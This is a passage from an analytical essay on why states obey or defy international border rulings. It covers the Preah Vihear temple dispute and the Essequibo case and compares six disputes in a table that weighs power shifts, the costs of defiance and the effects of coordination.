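Preah Vihear is an ancient temple on a cliff between Thailand and Cambodia. Thai troops occupied it after France left Cambodia in the 1950s, and Cambodia, which was much weaker, sued at the International Court of Justice in 1959. Thailand had earlier accepted the court's jurisdiction in general terms. It argued that this acceptance was no longer valid, but the court disagreed and heard the case against Thailand's will.

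A 1904 treaty put the border along the watershed, which favored Thailand. But a map that French officers drew in 1907 put the temple in Cambodia, and Thailand did not object to it for decades. In 1962 the judges ruled by nine votes to three that Thailand had accepted the map's border and must withdraw from the temple.

Thailand protested but withdrew within weeks. Cambodia could not have forced it to leave, so Thailand probably complied because it cared less about the temple than about its reputation and its relations with other governments. Thailand also relied on the United States for protection while communists were advancing in neighboring Laos, and may not have wanted another crisis on its eastern border.

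Thailand obeyed the judgment as narrowly as it could, building a fence close to the temple and keeping the land beyond it. After UNESCO listed the temple as a World Heritage Site in 2008, Thai and Cambodian troops clashed there several times over the next three years. Cambodia asked the court to explain its judgment. In 2013 the judges unanimously ruled that Cambodia owned the whole promontory on which the temple stands, but they did not decide who owned a nearby hill or where the rest of the border ran.

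Most of the fighting in 2025 concerned places that no court had ruled on. In July the Thai and Cambodian armies fought for five days at several points along the border, and at least 48 people died, according to Dawn's *Thailand and Cambodia sign truce to halt fierce border conflict*. Cambodia had asked to take four other areas to the ICJ, but Thailand no longer accepts the court's jurisdiction. Thailand has less to gain from a ruling than Cambodia, which is "outgunned and outspent" by the Thai military, according to Cebu Daily News' *Ceasefire between Cambodia, Thailand takes effect Dec. 27* (2025).

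Outside pressure stopped the fighting in July. Diario y Radio Universidad Chile's *Tailandia y Camboya acuerdan "alto el fuego inmediato"* (2025) reports that President Trump threatened to withdraw trade privileges unless both sides agreed to a truce. Thailand and Cambodia signed a fuller declaration in October, but Thailand suspended it after a mine injured Thai soldiers. Fighting resumed in December and lasted about three weeks. The official death toll is 47, while Dawn reports at least 101 deaths.

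A new truce on 27 December kept troops where they were and left the border for later talks. In August 2026 a Thai general said troops should stay in those positions. Cambodia's information minister replied that the truce was not a boundary treaty, as Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Information Minister* (2026) reports. A temporary line can become a focal point if it lasts, so Cambodia has a reason to keep objecting to it and Thailand has a reason to keep its troops there.

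### Guyana and Venezuela: an award that lasted 60 years

In the 1890s Venezuela and Britain both claimed the Essequibo region, which makes up about two-thirds of Guyana. Britain then ruled Guyana and had the world's strongest navy. Venezuela could not hope to win a war and had long asked for arbitration. Britain agreed in 1897 under pressure from the United States. In 1899 a tribunal of two British judges, two Americans and a Russian gave Venezuela the mouth of the Orinoco River and Britain most of the rest, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Guyana, Venezuela, and the Essequibo*.

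Venezuela accepted the award for six decades. Guyana's lawyers have told the ICJ that Venezuelan officials celebrated it, helped mark the border and published at least 16 maps showing the border (Guyana's Department of Public Information, *Venezuela accepted 1899 Award for over 60 years*). This is one side's case, but Venezuela's long acceptance is not in serious doubt.

Venezuela declared the award void in 1962, citing a memorandum by one of the lawyers who had represented it in 1899. The memorandum, made public only in 1949, alleged a secret political deal. Guyana's lawyers reply that nothing else supports the allegation. The memorandum may explain Venezuela's legal argument, but the coming shift in power fits the timing at least as well, because Britain was giving up its colonies and Venezuela would soon face a much weaker neighbor. In 1966, the year Guyana became independent, Venezuelan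 troops took the Guyanese half of Ankoko, an island in a border river.

Venezuela has never tried to seize the rest of the region, and its restraint could depend on outsiders. Suppose it would have an 80 percent chance of winning a war against Guyana alone and no chance if the United States intervened, and that either way it would suffer losses equal to 15 percent of the region's value. If Venezuela thinks intervention is 80 percent likely, its expected net gain from war is only 1 percent of the region's value. If that estimate falls to 50 percent, the expected net gain rises to 25 percent. Oil discoveries off the coast since 2015 have also raised the region's value relative to the losses from fighting over it.

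The United States' position has become less clear. Its forces removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and it has since worked with his successor, Delcy Rodríguez. In November, unnamed sources reportedly claimed that an American official had suggested letting Venezuela control part of the Essequibo. The official denied it, and Guyana said Washington had assured it that nothing had changed, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Again Rejects Guyana Border Court* (2026).

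Guyana took the case to the ICJ in 2018. An agreement that Venezuela signed in 1966 let the UN secretary-general choose how to settle the dispute, and he had chosen the court. In 2020 the judges ruled that this gave them jurisdiction. In 2023 they ordered Venezuela not to change the situation in the territory while the case continued, and in 2025 they ordered it not to hold elections there. Venezuela rejected the 2025 order but attended the final hearings in May 2026, while insisting that it did not recognize the court.

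Guyana wants the court to order Venezuela to leave Ankoko, repeal its laws annexing the region and destroy official maps that include it, as well as confirming the border (Guyana's Department of Public Information, *Guyana asks ICJ to order Venezuela to withdraw from Ankoko*, 2026).

As of late November 2026 the court had not ruled or announced a date, and Homeland Security News Wire expects a judgment in 2027. ABC Color's *Venezuela reitera su rechazo al laudo de hace 127 años* (2026) reports that Venezuela had already announced it would not endorse the decision. Since Guyana already holds almost all the land, a ruling in its favor would require little of Venezuela on the ground beyond leaving Ankoko. A ruling that the award was void would be much harder for Guyana to obey, as its government has promised to do.

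### Comparing the six

Nobody can observe a bargaining range directly. If a state's obedience is the only evidence that a verdict was within the range, the claim that states obey such verdicts is circular. The judgments in this table therefore rely on other evidence where possible, such as who had won the last war, but they are still uncertain.

| Dispute | Was the verdict in the bargaining range? | Cost of defiance | Later shift in power | Main effect of the ruling |
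|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordeaux | No verdict | Disgrace, but each king could blame the other | Peter's navy gained the advantage | None |
| Beagle Channel | Probably not, until talks separated the islands from the sea | Low at first | Argentina lost the Falklands War | Coordinated later talks on who owned the islands |
| Aouzou Strip | Probably, after Libya's defeats in 1987 | Moderate, because Libya was already under sanctions | Little; the main shift came before the ruling | Coordinated the withdrawal |
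| Badme | No, since Ethiopia had won the war | Low | Alliances changed in 2018 and again after 2022 | Clarified the border but did not move Ethiopia |
| Preah Vihear | Probably, because the temple was worth little compared with a war | Moderate in 1962 | Thailand remained stronger | Coordinated on the temple but not the rest of the border |
| Essequibo | Yes in 1899; now it depends on the United States | High against Britain, uncertain now | Large, once Britain left | Coordinated for 60 years |

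The most useful comparison is between Aouzou and Badme. In both, two African neighbors had fought a war, agreed to a binding decision and received one based on colonial treaties. Libya obeyed after doing badly in its war, but Ethiopia refused after winning its own. The theory of self-enforcing verdicts predicts this pattern, which also fits Gent and Shannon's finding about rulings against the stronger side. But Libya was also isolated and Ethiopia had powerful friends, so differences in the consequences of defiance explain the outcomes equally well, and two cases are not enough to separate these explanations.

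Preah Vihear is harder to explain by military strength, because Thailand was stronger and still withdrew. One possible reason is that little was at stake. Thailand was less accommodating when the dispute widened to the surrounding land, and later to much of the border.

The Essequibo award is the clearest example of a verdict that lost its authority when power shifted. In the Beagle dispute, a change in the loser's fortunes made the dispute easier to settle. At Badme, neither side became strong enough to impose a new border, but changing alliances made the old ruling first acceptable and then almost irrelevant.

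None of the five rulings showed who would win a war, though in Aouzou and Badme a war had already shown much of this. The judges clarified the law, but that settled a dispute only when the loser could accept the ruling. Ethiopia kept its troops in Badme even after it knew the commission had placed the town in Eritrea.

No court used force to compel anyone either. The most direct outside pressure in these cases was Trump's trade threat in 2025, which produced a truce and was unrelated to any verdict. Coordination fits more of the cases, especially Aouzou and the 60 quiet years in the Essequibo, though in both the loser was also unlikely to win a war.

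A ruling on the Essequibo could still help governments outside the case coordinate their responses. The US embassy in Guyana has said that states should respect the 1899 border unless "a competent legal body" or both countries set a new one. If Washington means this, a judgment for Guyana would make American support more likely and a Venezuelan attack less attractive, whether or not Venezuela recognizes the court. *AG Nandlall calls for clear, unambiguous ICJ ruling on 1899 Award* (Guyana's Department of Public Information, 2026) reports that Guyana's attorney general asked the judges for an unambiguous decision and warned that any ambiguity could encourage Venezuela. He seems to have had a similar effect in mind.

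The cases also don't support Posner and Yoo's preference for tribunals created for a single dispute. The losers eventually rejected all three awards by such tribunals, over the Beagle Channel, Badme and the Essequibo, whereas both final ICJ judgments led troops to withdraw. The stakes may explain this better than the type of court, since Libya gave up an empty desert and Thailand a ruined temple. In the coming judgment on the Essequibo, a permanent court will rule for the first time in these six disputes on territory that one side considers essential to its survival.
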